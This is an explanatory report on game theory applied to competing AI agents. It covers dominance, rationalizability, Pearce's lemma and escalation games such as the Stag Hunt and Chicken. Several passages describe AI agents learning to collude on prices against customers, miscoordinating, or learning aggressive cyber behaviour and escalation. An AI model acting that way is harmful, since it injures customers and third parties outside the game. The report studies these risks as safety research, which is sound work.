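# Why dangerous strategies between AI agents are often not dominated

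## Games, beliefs and dominated strategies

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One strategy dominates another if it leaves the player better off no matter what everyone else does, so a player who understands the game has no reason to use the dominated one. Dominance now matters in practice because AI agents set prices and trade assets in competition with each other. Many of these agents learn from experience and tend to stop taking actions that never benefit them.

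In this report, a strategy is dangerous if it risks serious harm to others or to both sides, for example by escalating a dispute, issuing a threat, or arming or attacking first. If agents trained independently by different companies or governments all learn to drop bad strategies, we might hope that they will also drop the dangerous ones, without anyone having to build restraint into them.

The best support for the hope comes from research on pricing. In earlier simulations by Calvano and colleagues, two sellers set their prices using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. The sellers usually learned to collude, typically capturing about 70 per cent of the difference in profit between competition and monopoly. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, proved that a broad class of other learners cannot collude. The class includes any agent that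 learns to avoid actions that have almost always done worse than some alternative, and two such agents end up close to the competitive price. *Uncoupled Bandit Learning towards Rationalizability* (2021) calls the elimination of all dominated actions a natural and essential goal for any multi-agent system.

In that market the harmful strategy is also the dominated one, but harm and dominance are different properties. Whether a strategy is dominated depends only on the payoffs of the agent that uses it, while its danger depends on what it does to everybody. A colluding seller harms customers, who are not players in the game, and passes up a profit that it could make by undercutting its rival. Aggression, by contrast, often benefits the agent that uses it. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), two players who both cooperate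 get 3 each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a learner that drops dominated strategies drops cooperation. The peace research institute SIPRI describes a similar danger in cybersecurity, where the attacking and defending agents of two rival states might each learn that more aggressive behaviour is the fastest way to their goals. Many other strategies are neither dominant nor dominated. They do better than the alternatives against some opponents and worse against others, so eliminating dominated strategies does not remove them.

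### Players, payoffs and beliefs

A game is defined by its players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants the outcome. For a trained agent, the payoff corresponds to the reward that its learning algorithm is designed to increase.

A strategy is a complete plan for a game, which may last more than one move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a simulated AI development race to compare people with language models. In each round, a player chooses Safe or Unsafe. Within a single round, Unsafe strictly dominates Safe because it brings more progress and a higher immediate payoff whatever the opponent chooses. Over the whole race, though, Unsafe rounds raise the chance that the winner suffers a setback, so the best plan depends on the level of risk and on what the other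 players are likely to do. In the benchmark evolutionary model, the most common plan is to play Unsafe throughout when the maximum risk is 0.10, and to start Safe and then copy the opponent when it is 0.90. An action that is dominant in one game can therefore stop being dominant when it becomes one step in a longer game.

The table illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose a bakery chooses between two opening times, A and B, while the café next door chooses among three menus, X, Y and Z. Each cell gives the bakery's profit and then the café's. The numbers come from *Rationalizability and Iterated Dominance*, a set of teaching notes from Ohio State University, and the shops are only an illustration.

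| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

A belief is the set of probabilities a player assigns to what the others will do. If the bakery gives menu X a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, opening time A earns it 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average and B earns 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A is then its best response, meaning the strategy with the highest expected payoff given that belief. If the bakery lowers the probability of X to 0.2 and raises the others to 0.4 each, A earns 0.6 and B earns 1.6, so B becomes the best response. A strategy can be a best response to a belief even if the belief is wrong.

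Nash equilibrium adds the requirement that players' beliefs about each other are correct. It is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. In the table, only B with Z qualifies. Against Z, the bakery earns 1 from B and nothing from A, and against B, the café earns 2 from Z, 1 from Y and nothing from X. Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that rationality alone does not guarantee accurate beliefs, which must be assumed separately. That is a large assumption to make about agents from different developers that have never met.

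### Striking out strategies

Menu Y strictly dominates menu X for the café, because Y earns 5 and X earns 3 if the bakery plays A, and Y earns 1 and X earns 0 if the bakery plays B. No belief about the bakery could therefore make X worth serving. The bakery has no dominated strategy at first. But if it knows that the café maximises profit, it can strike out the X column. In the remaining table, B earns the bakery 3 or 1, depending on the café's menu, while A always earns 0, so the bakery can rule out A as well. If the café can follow this reasoning, it compares Y and Z only against B and picks Z.

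Iterated elimination removes the strictly dominated strategies from a game, then those that have become strictly dominated in the smaller game, repeating this until no remaining strategy is strictly dominated. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rationalizability*, a chapter of lecture notes, explains what each round assumes. The first round assumes only that players are rational, the second that they also know the others are rational, the third that they also know the others know this, and so on. The surviving strategies are called rationalizable. Each is a best response to some belief that gives weight only to other players' rationalizable strategies, provided that, with three or more players, beliefs may treat the opponents' choices as correlated. In a finite game, the order of removal does not affect the result. Agents that learn can sometimes reach the same result without reasoning about each other.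 For example, a bakery whose neighbour has stopped serving X will see from its own accounts that A is doing badly.

Elimination ends at B with Z, where the shops' payoffs are 1 and 2. Both shops would have preferred A with X, where each gets 3, but elimination removed that combination even though both played sensibly and neither bore the other any ill will.

A strategy is strictly dominated if some fixed alternative does better in every case. It is weakly dominated if some fixed alternative never does worse and does better at least once. Only strictly dominated strategies can be safely deleted. MIT OpenCourseWare gives an example in which two players get 1 each if both pick their first option and 0 otherwise. The second option is weakly dominated, yet a player who is certain that the other will pick it loses nothing by picking it too, and both players picking it is a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán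 adds that deleting weakly dominated actions can change the set of equilibria, and that different orders of deletion can give different answers.

Eliminating strictly dominated strategies often achieves very little. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. For both players, heads is a best response to one belief about the other's choice and tails is a best response to another, so neither strategy can be eliminated. The game's only Nash equilibrium has both players choosing at random with equal odds. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, this is the general problem with the method, since elimination usually stops too early and leaves too many strategies to predict much. This is a serious limitation for safety, because elimination helps only if the dangerous strategies are among the few it removes.

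### Domination by a mixture

A strategy can be strictly dominated even though no single alternative beats it. The smallest example comes from Garrido-Merchán. The first player has three actions and the opponent has two. The table shows only the first player's payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 4 | 0 |
| **a₂** | 0 | 4 |
| **a₃** | 1 | 1 |

Against Left, a₃ does worse than a₁ but better than a₂, and against Right the comparison is reversed, so neither a₁ nor a₂ dominates a₃. But the player could toss a coin and play a₁ on heads and a₂ on tails. This is a mixed strategy, one that picks among actions with fixed probabilities, and its expected payoff is 2 in either column, against 1 for a₃. Any mixture of the two that plays a₁ with a probability between one quarter and three quarters also dominates a₃. The advantage is an average, so on any given toss the player may get 0 when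 a₃ would have guaranteed 1.

If the payoff of a₃ is raised from 1 to 3, a₃ is no longer dominated, because no mixture of a₁ and a₂ can guarantee more than 2. A player who is certain of Left still does better with a₁, and one who is certain of Right does better with a₂, but a player who thinks the two about equally likely does best with a₃. An action can therefore be worth taking purely because the player is unsure, and a general theorem links this kind of justification to the absence of dominance.

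Someone who compares an agent's actions only two at a time, without considering mixtures, will miss some that could safely be removed. Garrido-Merchán points out that the correct test is to solve a small optimisation problem (a linear program) for each action, which searches for any mixture of the other actions that beats it in every column.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game between AI agents in which this detail decides the outcome, although they use it to make a different point. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. People care only about the overall quality, which equals the lower of the two choices. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if they tie. No single choice strictly dominates 7, because only 0 does better than 7 against an opponent that chooses 0, and 0 earns 4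 instead of 9 against an opponent that chooses 7. But a mixture that plays 6 with probability 0.8, and 4 and 0 with probability 0.1 each, earns more than 7 on average whatever the opponent chooses. Once 7 is eliminated, a similar mixture eliminates 6, and this repeats until the only rationalizable choice is 0, which gives the worst possible service.

The payoffs in this game differ from what people want by at most 4, and a longer scale of qualities makes the relative gap arbitrarily small. Conitzer and Oesterheld still expect typical learning algorithms to converge on 0. Nisan and Zerah's theorem can't settle whether they do, because it covers only strategies that a single alternative strictly dominates. Whether or not the algorithms converge on 0, the example is strong evidence against the simple form of the hope, because the strategies that elimination removes are the good ones.

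### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

Interacting agents can cause several kinds of harm, and the pricing result and the quality game are examples of different kinds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

Agents miscoordinate when they have the same objective but fail to act on it together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this by training one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the German petrol market, where margins in places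 with two competing stations rose by 28 per cent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

They use "conflict" to mean any outcome between agents with partly opposed objectives that could be improved for one of them without making another worse off. This includes wars, lawsuits and an overfished lake. It would also include the bakery and the café ending up with 1 and 2 when they could have had 3 and 3. The argument about dominance concerns the violent and coercive kinds of conflict. Nisan and Zerah's theorem is about collusion, and the hope is to apply its lesson to conflict.

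Hammond and colleagues also give a reason not to expect conflict to fade as agents improve. Better communication and better models of other agents should reduce miscoordination, but conflict and collusion arise from the agents' objectives, so more capable agents may produce worse results. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, some of the report's warnings have already come true, including the warning that groups of agents could together develop dangerous capabilities that no individual agent has.

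Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* contains an argument closely related to the dominance argument. The essay is about why highly capable and rational agents might still fight at a cost to all of them. One of its examples is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Each driver may think the other is likely enough to swerve that keeping going is the best choice, and if both are wrong, they crash. Clifton classifies this as miscoordination, though by Hammond and colleagues' definitions it is conflict, because the drivers want different things. The essay explains the crash in terms of beliefs and does not discuss dominance, but swerving does not dominate keeping going, since a driver whose opponent swerves does better by keeping going.

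## Why every undominated strategy is a best response to some belief

Keeping going in Chicken is a best response to some belief, and so is any other strategy that isn't strictly dominated. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) proved that in finite games, where each player has a finite number of strategies, a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when no belief makes it a best response.

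This result, known as Pearce's lemma, means that if nothing strictly dominates an aggressive strategy, an agent with a suitable belief about the other side can rationally choose it.

### The proof

One direction is easy to prove. If a mixture of strategies does better than a given strategy against everything the other players might do, it also does better on average under any belief about what they will do. The given strategy is therefore never a best response.

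The other direction is easier to see on a graph. In the earlier game, the first player has actions a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the opponent chooses Left or Right. We can plot each action as a point, with its payoff against Left on the horizontal axis and its payoff against Right on the vertical axis. a₁ lies at (4, 0) and a₂ at (0, 4). Mixtures of these two lie on the straight line between them, and mixtures of all three actions fill a triangle. One point strictly dominates another if it lies higher and further to the right.

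If the player believes Left has probability p, a point (x, y) has an average payoff of px + (1 − p)y. Points with the same average payoff lie on a straight line, which slopes downwards unless the player is certain of Left or Right. Changing the belief tilts the line. An action is a best response if no part of the triangle lies above or to the right of the line through that action.

When a₃ has payoffs (1, 1), it is not a best response to any belief. Its average payoff is always 1, while a₁ and a₂ average 4p and 4(1 − p), the larger of which is always at least 2. If a₃ has payoffs (3, 3) instead, it is a best response for any p from one quarter to three quarters.

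The same idea works for any strategy that nothing strictly dominates:

1. Mark all the points that the player can reach by mixing actions. This region has no dents, because a mixture of two mixtures is itself a mixture.
2. Mark all the points that are both higher and further right than the strategy. The player can't reach any of them, since a reachable one would dominate the strategy.
3. A straight line can always separate two regions that have no dents and do not overlap. Here it must pass through the strategy's own point, which belongs to the reachable region and sits at the corner of the other one.
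4. The line can't slope upwards, because the upper region extends without limit both upwards and to the right, and a rising line would cut through it. The line therefore corresponds to a belief.
5. No reachable point lies beyond the line, so the strategy is a best response to that belief.

If the opponent has more than two actions, the graph needs more dimensions and a flat surface replaces the line, but the argument is the same. Every strategy therefore has either a mixture that dominates it or a belief that supports it, never both, and the linear program described earlier can determine which.

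### Three or more players

With several opponents, the proof yields a probability for each combination of their actions. These probabilities may be correlated, meaning that learning what one opponent did would change what the player expects of another. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, explain that the equivalence can fail if beliefs must treat the opponents as independent. The set of independent beliefs is not convex, because averaging two of them usually produces a correlated belief.

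Dean's *Homework 1*, a problem sheet for a game theory course, gives a case that we can restate as a betting game. Two players each choose red or blue, and a third picks one of four bets on the result. The student must find one missing payoff, and 6 is a value that works.

| Third player's bet | Both red | One of each | Both blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Blue** | 0 | 0 | 10 |
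| **Match** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Safe** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the third player is certain the others will match but has no idea on which colour. Match then earns 6, Red and Blue earn 5 each, and Safe earns 4. Match is a best response to this belief, so nothing strictly dominates it.

However, Match is not a best response to any belief in which the others choose independently. If each of the others is equally likely to choose either colour, they match only half the time, and Match earns 3 while Safe earns 4. If each chooses red with a probability of 0.8, Match earns 4.08, but Red earns 6.4. Independent choices match often only when one colour is much more likely than the other, and then betting on that colour earns more than Match.

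Game theorists have disagreed about which beliefs to allow. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, required each player to treat opponents' choices as independent, because players who choose separately cannot affect each other. With three or more players, this requirement leaves a smaller set of justifiable strategies. Robert Aumann objected that two opponents who went to the same school might have similar dispositions, so a player could believe their choices are correlated.

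Hillas and Kohlberg agree with Aumann on this point, and their argument doesn't require any special connection between the opponents. They imagine a third player watching two others play a Stag Hunt. In their version, the risky option gives each player 9 if both choose it and nothing to a player who chooses it alone, while the safe option gives 7 or 8. The third player doesn't know whether people generally play safe in such games, so seeing one player's choice would be evidence about people in general, and therefore about the other player, even though the two chose separately.

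This argument seems even stronger for AI agents, since two agents built on the same underlying model have much more in common than two former classmates. It is therefore sensible to allow correlated beliefs, and the lemma then holds in full. The question of correlation doesn't arise in a conflict between only two agents.

### Beliefs that rule nothing out

A similar result holds for weak dominance. In a finite game, a strategy is not weakly dominated exactly when it is a best response to some belief that gives every combination of the others' actions positive probability. Pearce proposed a stronger form of his theory for players who are "cautious" as well as rational, meaning that they never completely rule out any possibility.

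Bernheim illustrates the difference with a game suggested by Mark Machina. Two players each name a positive whole number, and whoever names the lower one wins 1 from the other. Naming 1 is the only sensible choice, since it can never lose. Yet a player who is certain that the opponent will say 1,001 can justify saying 1,000, the opponent could justify 1,001 by expecting 1,002, and so on without end. Bernheim notes that such a choice is not strictly irrational and looks foolish only because nobody could plausibly be so certain.

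Dangerous strategies can be best responses even for a cautious player, meaning one who rules out none of the other player's actions. Caution removes only strategies that depend on certainty about what the other player will do. In Chicken, a driver who is nearly sure that the other will swerve, but rules nothing out, still does best to keep going.

### What common knowledge of rationality leaves

A belief can support a strategy and still be unreasonable. The bakery in the earlier example does best to open at time A if it expects the café to serve menu X, but no profit-maximising café would serve X. Bernheim and Pearce independently introduced rationalizability in *Econometrica*, partly to exclude such beliefs.

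Bernheim's version assumes that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events and maximise their expected payoff, and that this is common knowledge. A player must then be able to justify her belief about an opponent's choice with a belief that the opponent might hold, justify that belief in the same way, and so on without end. No step can rely on a strategy that nobody could have a reason to play.

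Aggression in Chicken meets this demanding standard. Suppose Anna keeps going because she expects Ben to swerve. She thinks he will swerve because he expects her to keep going, given her reputation for never swerving. This reasoning can continue indefinitely without attributing a mistake to either driver. If Ben reasons the same way about Anna, both keep going and crash. The crash is not a Nash equilibrium, because each was wrong about what the other would do, but both drivers were rational and each believed the other was too.

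More reasoning about rationality would not have prevented the crash. According to a theorem in MIT OpenCourseWare, any rationalizable strategy is consistent with common knowledge of rationality, and both strategies in Chicken are rationalizable, as they are in Matching Pennies. Bernheim found that having too many rationalizable strategies is a severe problem in games where players choose from a continuous range and their best responses vary smoothly. If such a game has more than one Nash equilibrium, it has infinitely many rationalizable strategies.

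The extra strategies are not always bad for the players. In one of Bernheim's examples, each player has four strategies, and the only Nash equilibrium gives each a payoff of 3. If the players instead use only two other rationalizable strategies and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5.

Common knowledge of rationality can also lead to a single answer. In a game analysed by MIT OpenCourseWare, each student names a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match two thirds of the class average. Nobody should name more than about 67, and once everyone knows this, nobody should name more than about 44. Repeating the argument eventually leaves only 0.

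That answer depends heavily on everyone knowing what the others want. If 10 per cent of the students want to be as far from the average as possible, they name 100. The only rationalizable choice for the rest then rises to about 17, and the average becomes 25. So even in a game where elimination works well, common knowledge of rationality is not enough if an agent is unsure about the other agents' payoffs.

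The definition of rationalizability needs care in games with infinitely many strategies. Apt's *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* gives an example with two firms that have no costs. Each can charge any price above 0 and up to 100, and the cheaper firm takes the whole market. A price of 50 is the best response to any higher price. No price is a best response to 50 or less, because a firm that undercuts its rival could always earn more by undercutting it by less.

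After one round of elimination, only a price of 50 is left for each firm. Pearce's procedure then compares only the remaining prices, so both firms keep 50. Bernheim's still includes the original prices in the comparison, so 49 beats 50 and no price is left. In finite games the two procedures agree if they allow the same kinds of belief, so the problem disappears for firms that must price in whole cents.

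### How much the lemma proves

Pearce's lemma guarantees that a supporting belief exists, but gives no reason to think that the belief is likely to be true, that the evidence supports it, or that any agent holds it. Suppose a₃ in the earlier game has a payoff of 2.01 whatever the opponent does. Nothing dominates it, but it is a best response only when the probability of Left is between 0.4975 and 0.5025, so hardly any player would have a reason to choose it.

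Bernheim similarly distinguishes what is rational from what is plausible. He borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two locals tend to go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building, so each pair usually meets. If a local has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, it is unclear where either should go. The players are equally rational in all three cases, and only their expectations of each other differ. Whether AI agents acquire accurate expectations depends on how they learn.

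The lemma isn't trivial, because some strategies can't be justified by any belief. For example, no belief justifies cooperating in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however much a player trusts the other. The lemma also doesn't follow from the definitions alone. When a₃ yields 1, at least one of a₁ and a₂ beats it under every belief, but neither beats it in every case. We need a proof that some fixed mixture does, and the betting game shows that this conclusion can be false when beliefs have to be independent.

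The objection is right that the lemma can't predict conflict, because a dangerous strategy might be a best response only to a belief so strange that no agent will ever hold it. But the lemma does show that competence alone doesn't guarantee that agents will never escalate. To support that guarantee, someone would have to show either that the payoffs make escalation a dominated strategy or that the agents won't hold the beliefs that make it a best response.

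The lemma also helps show that making agents more averse to risk would not eliminate their dangerous strategies. A risk-averse agent values a gamble at less than its average payoff, and a mixture is a gamble. If a mixture does not dominate a strategy, it still will not once the agent becomes more averse to risk. Greater risk aversion can, however, make a dominated strategy undominated.

Suppose the payoffs in the version where a₃ pays 1 are sums of money, and a risk-averse agent values 4 units only one and a half times as much as 1 unit. Nothing now dominates a₃, because no mixture of a₁ and a₂ guarantees an expected value above 0.75. The gamble a₁ is still the best response for an agent that is certain of Left, but the agent now needs to think Left at least two-thirds likely, rather than one half, before choosing it. Risk aversion can therefore make an agent less likely to gamble, but only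 by narrowing the range of beliefs under which gambling is a best response.

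## When fear of attack or hope of surrender makes escalation the best response

If nothing dominates an aggressive strategy, it is a best response to some belief about the other side. Those beliefs are easy to calculate when there are two players with two options each. In each game below, a player either holds back or escalates. The table lists one player's payoffs, and the other player's follow the same pattern.

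| Game | Both hold back | Holds back, other escalates | Escalates, other holds back | Both escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag Hunt** | 4 | −4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Chicken** | 3 | 1 | 5 | −10 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The Stag Hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Jervis (1978) applied it to relations between states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the rest go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, but he will chase a rabbit if he doubts the others will stay. Similarly, two armed rivals both prefer peace, but either will attack first if it doubts the other will keep the peace.

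Suppose a player thinks the other will escalate with probability q. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 4(1 − q) − 4q = 4 − 8q, and escalating has 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q. The player is indifferent when q is 1/6, which is called its threshold belief. Escalating is better when q is higher, so a 17 per cent chance of attack is enough to make either player attack, even though both prefer peace to every other outcome.

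In Chicken, if the other agent escalates with probability q, holding back earns 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q and escalating earns 5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q. Escalating is better when q is below 2/13, or about 15 per cent.

The two thresholds are almost equal, but a player should escalate when the chance that the other will escalate is above the threshold in the Stag Hunt and below it in Chicken. At a 10 per cent chance, for example, the player should hold back in the Stag Hunt and escalate in Chicken. At 50 per cent, it should do the opposite in each game. Players escalate in the Stag Hunt because they fear attack, and in Chicken because they are confident that the other will yield. Convincing a player that its rival is peaceful therefore prevents escalation in the Stag Hunt but encourages it in Chicken.

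In the Prisoner's Dilemma, escalating is the best response whatever a player believes the other will do, so holding back is dominated. Escalating earns 2 more than holding back if the other player holds back, and 1 more if the other escalates.

The same two comparisons classify any game of this kind. Against a player who holds back, escalating loses 1 in the Stag Hunt and gains 2 in Chicken. Against a player who escalates, it gains 5 in the Stag Hunt and loses 11 in Chicken. When escalating gains in one case and loses in the other, the best response depends on what the player expects the opponent to do, so neither action is dominated. Elimination removes escalation only if escalating loses in both cases.

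### Attacking out of fear

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other may have the same fear. Attacking to forestall an expected attack is called preemption.

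Schelling built a model to find out whether rational players' fears of attack could feed on each other, with a small initial risk growing at every round of "he thinks that I think". He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, whether through error, irrationality or a hidden preference for war, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. Both sides chose peace if both chances were low enough and attacked for certain if either was too high, so the risk did not grow step by step.

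Suppose Anna and Ben face the Stag Hunt payoffs, and Anna knows that Ben has a 10 per cent chance of attacking for no good reason. Holding back earns her 3.2 on average and attacking earns 2.8, so she holds back. If the chance is 20 per cent, holding back earns 2.4 and attacking earns 2.6, so she attacks. Even if Ben doesn't want war, he can predict her attack, so he attacks too and war becomes certain.

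The peaceful half of Schelling's result assumes that players will choose peace when both can see that it is best for both of them. Rationality does not guarantee this, even if neither player would ever attack by mistake. In the Stag Hunt, mutual attack and mutual restraint are both Nash equilibria, so both strategies are rationalizable, as they are in Chicken.

Schelling did describe how rational fear could build up gradually, through false alarms. A warning system can miss a real attack or mistake a flock of seagulls for one. For a given budget, a side that wants to miss fewer attacks must accept more false alarms, and a false alarm can lead it to attack by mistake. If one side fears attack more, it makes its system more sensitive. This usually increases the danger to the other side, which then makes its own system more sensitive.

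Both sides can end up worse off than if they had agreed to be less alert. In the simplest version of the model, where the two sides are alike and must have identical systems, they would do best with no warning system if a successful surprise attack is worth less to them than peace. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce because neither side can see how much evidence the other would require before firing.

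### The security dilemma and the advantage of striking first

A player's decision to attack depends on its fear of being attacked and on the threshold belief, which varies with how much the player gains by attacking first and how much it loses by waiting. Changing one payoff at a time in the Stag Hunt gives the following results.

| Change to the Stag Hunt | When escalating is the best response |
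|---|---|
| No change | The other's chance of escalating is above 1/6 |
| Attacking a player who holds back pays 3.5 instead of 3 | Above 1/11 |
| Attacking a player who holds back pays 5 | Always |
| Holding back against an attacker pays −9 instead of −4 | Above 1/11 |
| Holding back against an attacker pays 0 | Above 1/2 |
| Holding back against an attacker pays 2 | Never |

A small increase in the reward for surprise greatly lowers the threshold for attacking, because peace was already only slightly better than a successful attack. In Schelling's formula, peace is worth 1, simultaneous attack is worth 0, and a surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim. A player should then attack if the other's chance of attacking exceeds 1 − h. The player can tolerate a risk of up to one half when h is 0.5, but only one tenth when h is 0.9.

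A player can even gain by losing its ability to surprise its rival. In one of Schelling's examples, h is 0.5 and the rival has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally. A player who can surprise the rival will attack first, the rival foresees this, and both get 0. If the player couldn't surprise the rival, attacking would no longer be worthwhile, and both would do better on average. Schelling compares them to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their joint vault, and says that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

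States often change these thresholds by accident. Many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. In the Stag Hunt, one side's new weapons can make waiting more dangerous for the other. If the weapons lower the other side's payoff for suffering an attack from −4 to −9, its threshold falls from 1/6 to 1/11, even though nobody's intentions have changed.

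Arming can also change what each side believes about the other. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, telling the Senate in 1949 that the new NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors. Acheson added that a nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. A government that reasons like this will treat its rival's alarm as evidence of guilt, even though the treaty may have caused it, and will raise its estimate of the chance of attack.

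Jervis argues that the dilemma is most severe when offence has the advantage, meaning it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This advantage involves two separate questions. The first is whether a dollar spent on defence can offset a dollar the other side spends on attack, which mainly affects arms races. The second is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to absorb the first blow, which determines how dangerous a crisis is because it sets the payoffs for striking and waiting.

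At the start of the First World War, the powers' generals rushed to attack because they expected a short war in which whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation. Their navies faced the same enemies in the same crisis but prepared to defend themselves, because submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made attacking a fleet in harbour hopeless. This rough comparison fits the idea that the advantage of striking first explains the difference, although armies and navies differ in many other ways. Jervis also concedes that his theory cannot easily explain why the same powers had avoided war in several earlier crises.

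The generals were wrong about the payoffs. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thinks that armies aware of this would have rushed to their own trenches instead of attacking. Escalation can therefore be a best response in the game a player thinks it is playing but a poor choice in the real one. An agent that learned from experience of the real payoffs might correct the mistake, but a government can't repeat a world war to learn them.

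### Escalating in the hope that the other side yields

The main restraint in Chicken is the prospect of disaster. Each player loses 10 if both escalate, so escalating makes sense only for a player who is at least 85 per cent sure that the other will yield.

Players can weaken this restraint by replacing certain disaster with a risk of it. Schelling defines brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. He compares the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom. Someone who walks onto it while roped to an opponent may slip and drag the opponent down too, even if he is trying hard not to fall.

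Schelling gives the example of two people in a boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat, it might tip over whether he wants it to or not, so the other has a good reason to row. Governments can create this kind of risk through actions such as sending troops into a disputed area. Once forces are in contact, Schelling argues, what happens next may depend on faulty information, misjudged commitments or which officials are present when someone has to make a quick decision.

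Suppose that in Chicken, mutual escalation leads to disaster only one time in five, and otherwise both players stop in time and get 3 each. The expected payoff from mutual escalation is then 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 3 = 0.4. If the other player escalates with probability q, escalating earns 5(1 − q) + 0.4q = 5 − 4.6q, and holding back still earns 3 − 2q. Escalation is the best response whenever q is below 10/13, or about 77 per cent, compared with 15 per cent before. A player can therefore do better by escalating even if it thinks the other will probably stand firm.

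If the chance of disaster falls to one in ten, mutual escalation is worth 1.7, more than the 1 a player gets by yielding. Escalation is then better whatever the other player does, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Making mutual escalation less dangerous can therefore make disaster more likely. Chicken has a Nash equilibrium in which each player escalates with the threshold probability. If mutual escalation always causes disaster, the players escalate together about 2 per cent of the time in this equilibrium, so the chance of disaster is also about 2 per cent. If mutual escalation has a one-in-five risk of disaster, they escalate together about 59 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 12 per cent. These figures are not a forecast, because Chicken also has equilibria in which one player always yields and disaster never happens.

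Another weakness of the tactic is that the opponent may not yield quickly. Schelling considers a 1 per cent weekly risk of disaster that lasts until the opponent complies. If the opponent holds out for a year, the total risk is about 41 per cent. He also notes that if the first player can stop the process, the opponent may hold out in the hope that the first player loses his nerve. Each side then has a reason to continue, which depends on how long it expects the other to last.

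### When attacking never pays

Some attacks are bad choices whatever the attacker believes its rival will do. The usual example is a nuclear first strike against a country that is certain to retaliate. Suppose peace is worth 4 and a nuclear exchange is worth −10. If the rival is peaceful, attacking it lowers the payoff from 4 to −10. If the rival is about to attack anyway, striking first still leads to −10, because the strike can't destroy the weapons the rival will fire back.

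With these numbers, striking first is only weakly dominated, so a player who is certain that the rival is about to attack could still justify it. If striking first has any further disadvantage, such as losing a last chance to limit the war, it becomes strictly dominated.

The incentive to strike first depends on whether the weapons used for retaliation can survive an attack. Schelling argues that the situation is stable only if both sides can destroy each other no matter who strikes first. If only the side that strikes first can destroy the other, each may think it can disarm its rival by moving quickly, so each has reason to fear an attack.

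This reasoning leads Schelling to an unusual conclusion about arms limits, that larger forces on both sides can make a disarming attack harder. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile fired at it has an even chance of destroying one of its own. If it starts with 200 missiles, an attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. However, larger forces would also make any war that did break out more destructive.

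Making war more terrible does not always remove the incentive to escalate. Jervis observes that if mutual escalation becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game turns into Chicken. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes Chicken if its payoff for mutual escalation falls from 1 to −10. Escalation is then no longer dominant, but it is not dominated either, because a player still gains by escalating against someone who yields. In the Stag Hunt, however, the same change makes escalation dominated, because a player never gained from attacking a peaceful rival and now gains nothing from preemption either. The threat of a terrible war can therefore eliminate escalation between players who only fear each other, but players who hope the other will yield may still escalate.

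Assured retaliation also deters only some forms of aggression. Jervis pointed out that a state that protects its homeland with nuclear weapons still faces the problem of violence below the nuclear threshold. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a crisis in which two nuclear states want the same asset, but neither values it enough to launch a deliberate nuclear strike. They may still fight a conventional war over it, and that war could become nuclear. The most extreme action may be dominated while less extreme actions that could lead to the same disaster remain best responses to some beliefs.

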